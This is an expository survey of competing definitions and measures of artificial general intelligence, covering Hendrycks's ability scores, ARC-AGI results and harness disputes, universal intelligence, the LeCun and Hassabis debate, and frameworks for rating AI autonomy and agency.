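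Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. Anyone can therefore grade a newer model, and can reword the questions in case its developer trained it on the originals, though two graders may reach different totals. In August 2026 their website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the figure of 57% describes a model from 2025. Such figures go out of date quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, the third of François Chollet's puzzle tests, the human score is 100%. Leading models scored 0.51% when the test came out in March 2026, according to *Tycho* (2026), and by late November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2%. That gain cannot be converted into points for the ten abilities, and it does not show whether newer models would still score zero for memory storage.

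### Averages and bottlenecks

GPT-5's ten scores are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3, which give an arithmetic mean of 5.7 out of 10, or 57%. In an arithmetic mean, a point gained in one ability fully offsets a point lost in another. A system with nine perfect scores and no memory would therefore get 90%, the same as a system with 9 out of 10 for everything. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem, comparing a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

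The geometric mean is much less forgiving. It multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

(9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3)^(1/10) = 0

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are. GPT-5 therefore gets zero, as does GPT-4, which has four zeros, so this measure shows no improvement between them. The geometric mean is also extremely sensitive to very low scores. If GPT-5 had earned a hundredth of the memory points instead of none, its result would have been 39%. With a millionth of them, which no memory test could distinguish from zero, it would have been 15%.

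Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing one average by using a whole family of them:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores, and *p* controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even more. If *p* keeps falling, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati averages the result over all values of *p* between −1 and 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. The system with nine perfect scores and no memory would drop from 90% to below 40%.

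This coherence score reflects a weakness that the simple total does not, but its exact value depends on arbitrary choices, including the range of *p* and the tiny positive number that Fourati substitutes for each zero. Without that substitution, his geometric mean for GPT-5 would be zero instead of 16%. Fourati supports the score by noting that 24% is closer than the simple total to GPT-5's results on an earlier Chollet test, which were about 10% to 18% depending on the model version. This is weak evidence, because a share of puzzles solved and a share of human ability are not in the same units.

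It is also unclear whether a zero for memory should count so heavily. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, David Duffy compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that damages memory. He doesn't think such a deficit shows that someone lacks general intelligence. If he is right about people, anyone who treats the same deficit as decisive in a machine has to explain why the two cases differ.

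Weighting all abilities equally is also a choice, and Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that some abilities matter more because others depend on them. For example, a system that retains nothing cannot build on its experience, whereas a slow one can still learn. Reynolds offers illustrative weights, based partly on how closely each ability is associated with *g* in people, which range from 6% for speed to 14% for reasoning. Oddly, memory storage gets only 7%, less than under equal weights. The new weights raise GPT-5's total to about 64%. Reynolds also objects to testing a model only once. If it scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, the first score measured something temporary. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with resting on a theory that was not devised to judge AI, but notes that testers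 can still choose the weights, the memory conditions and how to combine scores.

These choices affect how far a system appears to be from AGI, but not whether it counts as AGI under this definition. Every method gives 100% to a system with full marks for all ten abilities and less to any other system. If someone set the threshold below 100%, the choices could also affect which systems count as AGI.

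### The argument that AGI is already here

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary in *Nature*, argues that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. It uses a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Like some of Searle's critics, Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines by their behaviour, as we judge each other. They consider no single test decisive, but think the evidence accumulates.

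They also reject several requirements as unfair. A generally intelligent system doesn't have to be perfect or to master every field, because no person does. It doesn't have to work like a human brain or surpass people. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes the three tiers of evidence that they use:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
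- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues hold that leading models have reached the Turing-test and expert levels. They argue that superhuman achievements cannot be required, since very few people have any. They answer many objections by pointing to people with similar limitations. Models state falsehoods with confidence, but people have false memories. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Models need far more data than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

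These comparisons work against anyone who holds machines to a higher standard than people. Daniel Story, another contributor to Daily Nous, finds an inconsistency in the reply about bodies. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but then call it anthropocentric bias to include tasks that involve moving and acting in the physical world. They can leave those tasks out only if they have a reason beyond their definition.

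The philosopher Tim Maudlin challenges the claim that behaviour is equally good evidence of intelligence in humans and machines. His example of an unintelligent machine that behaves well is a giant look-up table, much like Block's machine. He also compares judging intelligence to shopping for fruit. You can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but you would stop trusting a glance if you knew that many people had spent years making things that look like fruit. Knowing that an answer came from an unaided human brain is relevant evidence about how it was produced, and it is not biased to use that evidence.

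Research on human intelligence makes Maudlin's point more specific. People's abilities tend to be correlated, so we can learn a lot about someone from a short test. If a teenager wins a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad, we can safely assume that she can remember a conversation from yesterday. GPT-5's profile shows that we can't assume this about a machine. Expert ability in several fields may therefore be enough to establish general intelligence in a person but not in a language model, even if we care only about performance. The remedy is to test more abilities, which Chen and colleagues could accept.

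Quattrociocchi and colleagues object in a reply in *Nature* that benchmark results are a poor guide to how a system performs elsewhere. Developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on similar material. In medical studies, models kept giving accurate answers when key information was missing, which suggests that they weren't relying on it. Small changes in the material made them unstable. The reply also describes an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups' ratings often matched, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgement while models gave confident answers.

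That experiment supports two criticisms. When the models' ratings matched human ratings and only the reasoning differed, the models were less human-like but not below human level. Giving an unjustified rating when a careful person would have said "I don't know" is worse performance, so it also counts against the models under a human-level definition.

Gary Marcus is a co-author of both the reply and *A Definition of AGI*, although the reply warns against judging intelligence by sets of tests and the definition consists of tests. In both, serious gaps in ability matter. Chen and colleagues ask whether a system has enough ability to count as generally intelligent, and say that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, while Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether it falls short anywhere. A model with uneven abilities can therefore easily be AGI by the first standard and little more than halfway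 there by the second, even if both groups agree on what it can do.

### Which humans, and with what help?

Hendrycks and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, compare a machine with an individual, while Google DeepMind's levels of AGI use percentiles of human performance. A definition that requires a machine to equal the best expert at every task sets a standard that no person has ever met. At the other extreme, Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, imagines a company that announces a human-level AI. When a customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, it fails at both, and the company replies that most people would fail too. That reply is reasonable if "human-level" is read literally, but few people would want to buy such a product.

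The choice of people can also change a result even when nobody means to raise or lower the standard. In the Turing test experiments, LLaMa with its persona won 45% of its games among the students and 65% among the Prolific participants. The students may have caught it more often because they shared a campus and could ask questions about campus life. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their example questions are specific to English and not culturally neutral. A well-educated adult in Helsinki could probably name the president of the United States, as one question asks, but might do worse on the questions about American history and popular culture. A test written in Finland would favour different people and perhaps different models.

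The machine's tools raise a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues call some common aids "capability contortions" because they use a strength to cover up a weakness. A model can make up for poor long-term memory by rereading a huge amount of earlier text each time, and for unreliable recall by searching a database. They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task lasts for days or weeks, and that searching a database is no substitute for learning from experience. Reynolds adds that if a model starts inventing facts when it loses access to the database, its earlier score measured the database.

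A sceptic could answer that people keep diaries and look things up without being thought less intelligent. If GPT-5 earned all ten memory points by using a store of saved notes, its total would rise from 57% to 67%. A test of what a product can do should include the tools that come with it and let the people in the comparison use theirs, while a test of what the model itself has learned should take tools away from both.

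### Is human ability general?

Yampolskiy rejects the assumption behind all these comparisons, that humans are generally intelligent. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, and he argues that people do not meet this definition. Narrow AI systems can estimate a person's age and whether they smoke from an image of the retina, or recover a password from the sound of typing. He thinks unaided people could not learn to do either. He also quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its million or so fibres in a random order. The brain would still receive the same information, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual system depends on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image.

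On this view, people seem general to themselves because they think mainly of tasks they can understand. Intelligence tests have the same bias, since nobody would include a question that no human could answer. Yampolskiy concludes that human-level AI would not be AGI, and that AGI would be the same as superintelligence.

Some of Yampolskiy's examples are weaker than others. For instance, nobody has shown that a person who practised with retinal images for a lifetime would learn nothing from them. He suggests estimating how long a human would need to learn a task and showing that it exceeds 120 years, but he doesn't carry out the calculation. A bigger problem is that no known person, animal or machine meets his standard, so it cannot help anyone classify existing systems. Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, treats generality as a matter of degree and describes human intelligence as general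 only within the range of human experience.

Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence and suggest that Turing would have agreed. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts that he would have, noting in Daily Nous that Turing's paper uses the word "intelligence" only once after its title. Yampolskiy's argument implies that comparing a machine with humans can show whether it could take a person's place in the things people do, but not how it would handle problems that no person can solve. A machine that did well on those problems might still be unable to remember a conversation from the day before.

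## Advanced AI as breadth of ability or of learning

Some researchers think a definition of general intelligence shouldn't refer to people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for humans, dogs, flies, robots and programs without bodies. Tests designed for people are poorly suited to this. Some include memory and arithmetic tasks, which once seemed to be hallmarks of intelligence but are trivial for a computer. An IQ score also only compares a person with other people. A relative scale like this would be of little use for machines if some were thousands of times better than others, and every machine's score would change whenever engineers built better ones.

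The chess computer Deep Blue shows why breadth seems to matter. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. More skill at chess would not have helped, because Deep Blue lacked the ability to cope with a different problem. We can describe that ability without mentioning people, so a definition based on it avoids the choice of a comparison group. We would still have to decide which problems count, and that turns out to be just as difficult.

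### Doing many things and learning many things

Most papers do not define generality even when their argument depends on it, according to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. The eight notions that they found in machine learning are:

- The system can do a variety of tasks.
- It can learn any task through training, as opposed to performing a large number of predefined ones.
- It succeeds on tasks or data that were absent from its training.
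- It handles varied kinds of input and output, such as text, images and tables.
- It performs in ways that surprise people.
- It can pursue a variety of goals.
- It accepts problems stated in a general language.
- It represents information internally in a general form.

A system can be general in one of these senses and not in another. A phone with a thousand apps does a thousand tasks, but it cannot learn a new one, so somebody has to write another app. A method for training neural networks can, with suitable data, produce a network that finds tumours or one that plays Go, though each network may do only one job. Surprise is an odd item on the list because it depends on the audience, who stop being surprised once they are used to a system.

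The most important difference is between the tasks a system can do now and the tasks it can learn. The EU's legal category of general-purpose AI, for instance, depends on the tasks a model can perform. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult can do far more, but the child adapts quickly to new situations. They think the answer depends on how much time we allow. Solving a hard problem immediately depends mostly on experience, but given enough time, a machine might solve it with hardly any intelligence by trying a vast number of possible solutions. A definition based on the ability to learn any task is therefore not very informative unless it limits the time or practice allowed.

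Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig published "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" in the magazine *Noema* in October 2023. The essay's argument rests mainly on the range of tasks that language models could already do. They could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages and follow instructions for tasks that nobody had specifically trained them to do. The essay compares them to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and awkward to use but already general-purpose.

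The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach objects that language models learn too inefficiently, because they need far more data than a person does to acquire a skill. Chen and colleagues' comparison of a slow and a fast learner of chess is a good reply for chess, since both end up with the same skill. It is less convincing for the next skill they try to learn, because the slow learner will probably be slow again and may never succeed if only a few examples exist.

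### A measure with no humans in it

Legg and Hutter collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their mathematical version, an environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads and keeps the coins if it is right. One head is the best guess if the coins are fair, but an intelligent agent would notice if they were biased and change its guess. They used rewards instead of instructions because many agents, including dogs, could not understand an explanation of the goal.

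Their measure is called universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a random string of that length needs an extremely long program.
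- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as its total reward never exceeds 1.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents, on average, for preferring the simple explanation. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports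 linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

Deep Blue's universal intelligence is very low. It does extremely well in one environment, chess, which has a small weight because it is fairly complex, and badly in nearly all others. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score lower than a very basic program that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and future before each action, has the highest possible score, but no computer could run it. Legg and Hutter do not know how people would score, but they suggest that we may not do much better than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

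Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. Legg and Hutter proposed estimating it by testing an agent in a sample of randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test was not straightforward. The measure also ranks agents without a threshold score above which an agent counts as AGI.

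### Who chooses the weights?

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in or, more formally, on a reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Changing the machine changes each environment's complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits. This makes little difference to the complexity of an environment whose shortest program has a million bits. But the environment's weight halves with each added bit, so adding two bits divides it by four.

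Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. A specialist scores 1 in A and 0 in B, while a generalist scores 0.5 in A and 1 in B. On one reference machine, A has a complexity of 3 bits and B has 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. On another machine, A may have a complexity of 5 bits and B 3.

| Agent | A has 3 bits, B has 5 | A has 5 bits, B has 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1/8 + 0 = 0.125 | 1/32 + 0 = 0.031 |
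| Generalist | 0.5/8 + 1/32 = 0.094 | 0.5/32 + 1/8 = 0.141 |

The specialist scores higher with the first reference machine, and the generalist scores higher with the second. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could alter the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

Without that restriction, the effect can be enormous. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe an environment in which one opening move brings the maximum reward for ever and another brings nothing for ever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. An agent that happens to make the right opening move scores more than 0.999, and one that makes the wrong move scores less than 0.001, however clever they are afterwards. A similar choice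 of machine brings AIXI's score close to zero. They also prove that for any strategy a computer could follow, even doing nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the top as one likes. They call the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, "entirely subjective".

A defender can reply that nobody would choose such a contrived machine. Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but report that an attempt to define natural ones failed. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine does not help much, because somebody still has to choose the standard. The result shows that whoever picks the machine also determines the choice of environments, though it does not show that the choice between sensible machines makes much difference. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite universal intelligence as a definition that is presented as neutral but contains value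 judgements, and the choice of weights is one such judgement.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the problem affects every definition of AGI, because a system is general only in relation to a given mix of tasks. If the mix may include any task, some tasks will be impossible for every computer, such as telling for any program whether it will ever stop. If someone restricts the tasks, the restriction largely determines which systems count as AGI. Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix can mean that a system no longer counts as AGI. For example, a system that only just qualifies would fall below the threshold if the mix included a few more of the tasks it fails.

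### Does general intelligence exist?

Yann LeCun, whose optic nerve thought experiment appeared in the previous section, goes further. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that in December 2025, when he was about to leave Meta, he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. For example, he said, we are bad at chess because we cannot remember enough possible sequences of moves. Like Yampolskiy, he thinks we seem general only because we judge by "the problems that we can imagine", as Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him.

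Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But in theory, he wrote, a general system can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He regards both brains and AI foundation models as approximate versions of Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program. On chess, he found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

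According to Webull, an investment site, LeCun replied that the dispute was largely semantic. He conceded that the brain is a universal computer in theory, but said that it is hopelessly inefficient at most problems and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. A simple count supports the last claim. Sixty yes-or-no inputs can occur in about 10¹⁸ combinations, so there are about 2^(10¹⁸) possible functions that answer yes or no to each combination. If a brain can store 10¹⁵ bits, it has at most 2^(10¹⁵) states, so it can represent almost none of these functions.

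If this argument showed that people lack general intelligence, it would also show that nothing could have it. Nearly all those functions have no pattern, so the only way to represent one is to store its answer for every combination. No learner could get far with them, and hardly anyone would want it to. Legg and Hutter's formula gives such patternless cases almost no weight. Even if we accepted the argument, we would still need a word for the ability that distinguishes people from a calculator.

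Hassabis's version is too broad in a different way. If being able to learn anything in theory were enough for generality, an old desktop computer would qualify, because with enough time and memory it can run any program, including any learning program. Unlike the desktop, people can learn many useful things in a reasonable time without someone else supplying the program. LeCun and Hassabis could agree on that and still disagree about whether to call this ability "general", which LeCun would rather not do. He later co-wrote a paper that, according to The Decoder, proposes replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence".

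### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) had already proposed a definition consistent with much of what both of them say. He agrees that human intelligence is specialised. People are good at puzzles in two dimensions, worse in three and almost helpless in four, so he calls them general only within the range of human experience. He uses "universality" for ability beyond that range and does not consider it a reasonable goal for AI.

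His definition starts from the difference between skill and intelligence. Because a developer can "buy" skill at a known task with training data or a built-in solution, Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. It depends on:

- Scope: the range of tasks on which the tester compares systems.
- Priors: what the system knows before it starts.
- Experience: how much practice or data it gets.
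- Generalisation difficulty: how far the test situations differ from those it has practised on.

If two systems start with the same knowledge, get the same practice and then attempt the same unfamiliar tasks, the one that performs better is more intelligent. The tasks in a test of this should be new to the developers as well as the system, since otherwise the developers could work out the answers and program them in. Adding more tasks to a benchmark does not solve this problem if the developers know the tasks in advance.

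Chollet also separates the system that learns from the program it produces. A method for training networks to play games is an intelligent system in his sense, and the trained network is its product. Deep Blue is likewise a product of its engineers' intelligence. The distinction is less clear for a language model, because learning happens twice. Training turns an enormous amount of text into a model, and that model can then pick up a new task from a few examples in a conversation. Bach's objection is about the inefficiency of training, but a model could be very inefficient to train and still learn quickly from a few examples afterwards.

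Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale and argues that human intelligence is a necessary reference point. To compare people and machines fairly, he recommends tasks that assume only what he thinks people know from birth. This includes knowing that objects persist and move continuously, knowing that some things act to achieve goals, and understanding small numbers and basic geometry. The tasks should not use language or even symbols such as arrows. His definition therefore brings humans back as the source of the tasks and starting knowledge, but not necessarily as the standard to reach.

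Chollet does not present his definition as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that efficient learning captures the whole intuitive idea of intelligence, but says it is hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of it. A learned old judge who is slow to pick up new games might score low on Chollet's measure, but many people would still call her intelligent.

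### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet turned his recommendations into a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the competition built around the tests. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. At least two members of the public solved each of its puzzles without training. The best entry in that year's competition solved 24% of them, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*.

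Chollet's definition is about efficiency, so the percentage of puzzles solved is only part of the result. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

By March 2026, AI systems had nearly solved ARC-AGI-2, according to ddxgz's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models*. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, then released ARC-AGI-3, which consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player has to explore, find out what the controls do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and the human score is 100% in the sense that people could solve every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings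 tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and could finish a commercial video game. OpenAI traced part of the problem to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When that record grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

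The same difference explains the two results for GPT-6 Astra, which some executives have called AGI without naming a definition or test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports a best score of 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own way of managing memory. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes that it chose to write. With the adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. The best scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the adapter was far ahead at every setting:

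| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The better result was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike and supplies all the information needed to win. ARC Prize expects a future AGI to succeed under those conditions. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but its complaint is reasonable if the purpose is to compare models with people, because a person playing one of these games remembers why she made her last move. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

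With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after models learned to finish the games. Astra was therefore a more efficient learner than most of the people tested, measured by the experience it needed inside each game. People do better on other measures of efficiency, such as cost. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus a bonus for each one they completed, and estimates that the electricity to run a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

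Counting actions also leaves out everything the model learned beforehand. Chollet's definition requires the tester to account for priors and experience, and a language model has far more of both than any person could acquire. ARC-AGI-3 limits this advantage by using unfamiliar games that need little outside knowledge, but it cannot remove the advantage entirely, and developers had known the format and the public games for months before Astra came out. The result shows that Astra learns new games of this kind very quickly, but it does not answer Bach's objection to the amount of training data.

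ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". When it released ARC-AGI-3, it warned that solving the test would not prove that a system was AGI, and it has kept to that position. The test's 135 games are small, always respond to an action in the same way and have fixed goals, whereas real problems are often open-ended, so success at the games falls far short of the ability to acquire "any skill". ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

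ARC Prize has responded to each success with a harder test, and could be accused of moving the goalposts. Chollet has a principled answer, quoted by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. He thinks we will have AGI when it becomes impossible to create tests that are easy for humans and impossible for AI. On this view, each solved test is a failed attempt to find a remaining gap. One new test can refute a claim of AGI, but the claim is hard to confirm because nobody can show that no such test exists. This definition also gives test designers a great deal of influence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the concern that ARC-AGI measures aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect that it has become another benchmark on which companies compete for headlines.

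## Advanced AI as a system that acts on its own

Some writers think a machine that could learn any human skill, but did nothing until somebody typed a question, would lack what matters most about advanced AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as combining independence of action with breadth and competence, because Aguirre thinks this combination makes people so effective and would let machines replace them altogether. OpenAI's charter also describes AGI as "highly autonomous".

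The economic reason for having AI systems act on their own is that checking their work takes up people's time. Suppose an AI system does a job in 100 steps and a person needs a minute to check each one. The checking takes an hour and forty minutes, however fast the system is, and ten jobs running at once need ten people. If nobody has to check the steps, one person can start a thousand jobs and leave them running. But then nobody will notice if step 12 goes wrong, and the other 88 steps may build on the mistake.

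The value and the danger of such a system both come from its ability to act on its own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point out that a system can gain autonomy only if people direct or oversee it less often or less closely. They contrast an AI financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that can carry out trades worth millions of dollars. If both know the same things about markets, a test of financial knowledge would not distinguish them.

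The argument that independence matters is stronger if it is limited to systems that are already very capable, because how much these systems do on their own has a large effect on how useful they are and how much damage they can do. Independence alone does not make a system important, since a thermostat runs for years without supervision. A system can also cause harm without independence, because a person can act on dangerous advice from a program that only answers questions.

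### What makes something an agent

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) defines an agent as anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through "effectors", such as a robot's wheels. This definition is broad. In 1996, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser tried to separate agents from ordinary programs. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses and acts on that environment over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and affects what it senses later through its actions.

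A payroll program is not an agent by this definition. It reads the hours worked and prints payslips, but the payslips do not normally change what it reads next, and it stops when it has finished. A thermostat does qualify, because turning on the heating changes the temperature it senses. So even a very simple device can be an autonomous agent by this definition. Its "own agenda" can also come from someone else, as the thermostat's goal comes from whoever set the dial.

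Russell and Norvig used "autonomy" differently. They called a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than knowledge built in by its designer, determines its behaviour. A robot vacuum cleaner that follows a fixed path lacks autonomy in this sense, even if nobody supervises it.

In discussions of advanced AI, "autonomy" can mean any of these:

- Acting without supervision: nobody directs or approves each step.
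- Choosing the means: someone else sets the goal, and the system works out how to reach it.
- Choosing the goals: the system decides what to pursue.

A washing machine acts without supervision but chooses nothing. A satnav chooses a route, but the driver does the driving. A driverless taxi chooses the route and drives it unsupervised, but the passenger chooses the destination.

AI agents at OpenAI mostly choose how to reach goals that people set. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), they can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. But the line between means and goals depends partly on how precise the instructions are. A researcher who tells an agent to "make training cheaper" leaves it to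 choose aims that a more detailed request would have specified.

### Four dimensions of agency

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions of AI agents from computer science and drew four properties from them. They do not require an agent to have beliefs or desires like a person's. They rate each property from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. At level 0, a system can act only as its principal (the person or group it acts for) dictates. At level 3 it does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions, and at level 5 it does everything without oversight. They adapted these levels from a scale for self-driving cars.
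- Efficacy is the ability to perceive and change an environment. It depends on how large the effects are and where they happen. Limited effects rate 1 in a simulation, 2 if they reach the world only through people, and 3 if the system acts on physical objects itself.
- Goal complexity runs from pursuing one goal directly, through balancing many subgoals, to generating new goals without limit.
- Generality runs from a single task, such as one game, to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

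The systems they rated include Waymo's driverless car and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, equipped with tools such as control of a web browser.

| Property | Waymo car | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4: drives without human control, but may ask remote staff for help in unusual cases | 3: carries out long sequences of actions without direct supervision |
| Efficacy | 4: acts physically among other road users, often irreversibly | 3: works mainly through people, but can also operate software |
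| Goal complexity | 4: balances safety, speed, comfort and traffic rules | 4: coordinates several objectives over many steps |
| Generality | 2: driving and navigation | 3: language, analysis and computer use |

The car is ahead in autonomy and efficacy, and the language model is ahead in generality, so neither system is more advanced overall. The ratings apply to products, not to the underlying models. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same model can have a very different profile with new tools or in another environment.

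The numbers are less precise than they look. Moving from level 1 to level 2 of autonomy means automating a range of tasks instead of one, which overlaps with generality. AlphaGo, the Go program, picks every move itself, but it gets the same 3 for autonomy as Claude because people start and end its games and deal with technical faults. The ability to choose goals, which many people would regard as the highest form of autonomy, falls under goal complexity instead.

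### Ability or permission?

Researchers at Google DeepMind argue that autonomy should not be part of the definition of AGI at all. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rate what a system can do on one scale and how people use it on another, which has six levels:

| Level | Role of the AI | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil |
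| 1 | Tool | The human controls the task and automates minor parts | Checking grammar |
| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a human asks | Summarising a set of documents |
| 3 | Collaborator | Human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program |
| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, and the human guides it or does subtasks | Using AI to advance scientific discovery |
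| 5 | Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that acts alone, which they considered out of reach in 2023 |

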